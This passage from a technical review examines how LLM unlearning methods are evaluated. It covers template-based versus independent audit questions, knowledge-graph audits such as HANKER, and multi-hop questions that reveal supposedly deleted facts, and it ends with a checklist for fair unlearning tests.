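Training on questions mostly taught the models not to answer "Yes". With full training and gradient ascent, Llama had an effectiveness score of 0.622 after one pass over the questions, but it kept only 26.2% of its answers about neighbouring facts. After nine passes over the sentences, it scored 0.076 and kept 95.1%. In the worst cases, the models no longer gave any of the three permitted answers. The search counts a fact as known only if "Yes" is the most likely answer, so a model that can no longer follow the format appears to have forgotten everything. Across all 40 combinations,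 every effectiveness score above 0.6 came from a model that had changed more than a quarter of its answers about neighbouring facts.

#### Questions from the method's own templates

GraphSU, the method in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, is an example of how much a result can depend on who writes the questions. Its main test uses templates for direct questions, rewordings, aliases, reversed relations and several other forms. Some templates include a related fact from a neighbouring example in the graph, so the graph used to choose what to forget can also be used to write the test questions.

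The researchers therefore had another model, Qwen2.5-3B, write 736 questions, four for each of 184 targets. It saw the original question and answer but not the graph or the templates. They also compiled a harder set of 342 questions, all of which had led the original model to give the deleted answer. The table shows the share of questions for which the model leaked the answer after complete deletion on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors.

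| Questions | How the leak was detected | Seeds only | GraphSU | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | Original detector | 93.3% | 46.8% | 46.4 points |
| Independent, all 736 | Original detector | 96.2% | 93.5% | 2.7 points |
| Independent, all 736 | Similarity measured with the original model | 74.2% | 61.7% | 12.5 points |
| Independent, all 736 | Any of several detectors | 75.7% | 62.1% | 13.6 points |
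| Independent, 342 confirmed | Similarity measured with the original model | 78.9% | 65.2% | 13.7 points |
| Independent, 342 confirmed | Any of several detectors | 79.8% | 65.5% | 14.3 points |

The gains of 12.5 to 14.3 points that the researchers emphasise come from new detectors as well as new, independent questions, so they are not directly comparable with the 46.4 points on the templates. If the original detector is used throughout, the gain on the independent questions is 2.7 points. This may understate the gain, because that detector flags nearly every answer to these questions, which leaves little room for a difference. With any of the detectors, GraphSU still leaked the answer to more than 60% of the independent questions, which the main result does not show.

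### Writing the audit questions from a graph

Independent questions help only if they cover the facts that matter. A tester who asks a language model to write questions about a long text cannot tell which facts the questions miss. With a knowledge graph, the tester can write at least one question for every edge.

Jiang, Zhai and colleagues built a tool that does this, called HANKER in *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning via Knowledge Graph Traversal* (2025) and LUCID in *From Chaos to Clarity* (AAAI 2026). It extracts one graph from the texts to be forgotten and another from the texts to be retained. It drops every triple that appears in both, because the unlearned model is supposed to keep the facts in the retained texts. DeepSeek-V3 then writes up to five questions for each remaining triple, using the triple and its source passage.

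The researchers applied HANKER to MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning news articles and books that has only about 100 questions for each. HANKER extracted 24,763 facts from the news articles, kept 16,912 after removing the overlap, and produced 69,609 questions. It produced 111,855 questions from the books. The table shows how many questions about the news articles still led the model to give the reference answer. The first criterion required an answer to contain all the words of the reference answer, and the second required another model to judge that the meaning matched.

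| Model | MUSE, words | MUSE, meaning | HANKER, words | HANKER, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 33 | 19 | 4,688 | 23,605 |
| Negative preference optimisation, penalty for changed answers | 19 | 6 | 3,780 | 21,571 |
| Task vector | 33 | 10 | 4,853 | 23,808 |

Jiang and colleagues stress that HANKER finds over a hundred times as many cases as MUSE, but it also has about 700 times as many questions. The original model gave all the right words on 33% of MUSE's questions and 6.7% of HANKER's. The relative change after unlearning is more informative. Negative preference optimisation removed 42% of the correct answers on MUSE's questions under the first criterion and 68% under the second, compared with 19% and 9% on HANKER's. MUSE's small sample had made the unlearning look far more successful.

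The counts based on meaning should be interpreted cautiously. They are lower than the word counts on MUSE but about five times as high on HANKER, which suggests that the criterion behaves differently on the two sets. The researchers did not report how a model that had never seen the articles would do, so some of HANKER's questions may be answerable without any memory of the text. In a manual check of 100 passages from each collection, only 76% of the facts extracted from the news and 61% of those from the books were accurate. The answers were more accurate, at 91% and 84%, probably because DeepSeek-V3 could use the passage to correct a bad triple.

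#### Facts that appear in both texts

Removing facts that also appeared in the retained texts cut the news audit's 126,224 questions by 45%, but it cut the correct answers by over 70% under the word criterion and nearly 60% under the meaning criterion. The model was far more likely to answer questions about these shared facts correctly, as one would hope. Jiang and colleagues write that the overlap makes unlearning look more effective, but their own results suggest it makes unlearning look less effective, since a tester would mistake correct answers about retained facts for failures to unlearn.

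This step suits a request to remove a text, such as a newspaper's articles, but when the request is to remove a fact, it could hide what the tester is looking for. If a retained document mentions Camila's marriage, HANKER drops the marriage from the audit, although it is half of the path to the target. If a retained document states that Wyatt is her child, HANKER drops the target, even though the company has left it in the retain data and may be teaching it to the model again. A tester working on deep unlearning should treat the overlap as a list of conflicts to resolve, and keep the targets and the cut in the audit even when they also appear in retained documents.

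### Approaching a deleted fact through other facts

Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, build the test graph from the model's own answers. Before unlearning, they ask the model about a person, turn its replies into triples, and then ask about each new entity. They explore fewer new entities at each step to keep the graph small, and merge aliases. For a person in RWKU, the benchmark about famous people, this takes between 228 and 1,942 calls to a model. They need to build each graph only once because it can test every unlearning method.

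They then write questions that follow increasingly long paths through the graph. A one-hop question is "Who wrote *The Shining*?" A two-hop question is "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" If the model has unlearned Stephen King, it should answer neither. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on questions about people from RWKU, averaged over 12 unlearning methods.

| Question | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
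|---|---|---|
| **Should be forgotten** | | |
| One hop | 98.6% | 20.1% |
| Two hops | 97.2% | 27.0% |
| Three hops | 84.1% | 33.9% |
| **Should be retained** | | |
| Facts one step away | 98.9% | 61.7% |
| Facts two steps away | 98.1% | 67.7% |
| Same relations, other people | 99.1% | 76.5% |

After unlearning, the model still answered a larger share of the questions with more hops, even though the original model was less accurate on three-hop questions. The pattern held on two other small models. Using an alias for the middle entity raised two-hop accuracy further, from 27.0% to 29.4%. Prompting the model to work step by step made almost no difference. Even after the most effective unlearning method, the model could answer 28.1% of the three-hop questions, compared with 11.2% of the one-hop questions.

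Shah and colleagues say they test only questions the original model answered correctly. The original model's score of 84.1% on three-hop questions is inconsistent with this, unless that score includes questions they later filtered out.

These questions and the judge's rating test different things, so a model can pass either one and fail the other. To say who wrote the book about Jack Torrance, the model normally has to use the fact that Stephen King wrote *The Shining*, one of the facts it was meant to forget. A correct answer suggests that the fact is still there and that the direct question failed to bring it out. The judge's rating covers the case where the target fact is gone but other facts imply it.

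As in *Breaking Chains*, some of the correct answers may come from names that often occur together, such as Jack Torrance and Stephen King, rather than from the deleted fact.

#### What happens inside the model

Shah and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's layers, which process a question in sequence. They used Patchscopes, a technique that turns a layer's activity into readable words, to see where the model works out each name. For the one-hop question, Stephen King's name appeared mostly in the middle layers. For the two-hop question, the book's title appeared in layers 1 to 11 and the author's name in layers 12 to 32.

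They suggest that unlearning mainly disrupts the middle layers, where the model resolves direct questions, and leaves the later route intact. This would explain why a deleted fact survives in longer questions. But the analysis covers only the model before unlearning, so it shows that two routes exist, not that unlearning damages only one of them. Layers 12 to 32 also include much of the middle of this 32-layer model. A stronger test would repeat the measurement after unlearning, then disable the later layers' contribution and check whether the two-hop answers disappear.

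If this explanation is right, adding two-hop questions about the target to the forget set might remove knowledge that remains after unlearning with direct questions alone. The developer would have to test this with chains that were not in the training data. Otherwise, the test would again measure only what the model was trained on.

### A checklist for a fair test

1. Test only facts that the model knew beforehand. After negative preference optimisation, the model in the HANKER study failed to give all the right words on 94.6% of the news questions. That sounds like success, but it had already failed on 93.3% before any unlearning. The developer should record the original model's answers before training and use the questions it got right.

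2. Build the test graph separately from the graph that chose the forget set. It should come from another source, such as the original documents, and a different model should write the questions and judge the paths. If only one graph is available, the developer can set aside some paths before computing the cut and test on those.

3. Train a second model on a forget set of the same size. Extra wordings of the targets show how much of the gain comes from longer training, as in the control that Wang and colleagues ran. Supporting facts picked at random show whether the cut chose better than chance. All the models should train for the same number of steps, and several runs of each would show how much the results vary by luck.

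4. Report deleted supporting facts as a cost. The developer should list them apart from accidental losses, together with the share of spared supporting facts that the model can still give. For Camila's request, the company would state that it removed one fact at her request and her marriage to protect it, and whether the model still knows who Wyatt's father is.
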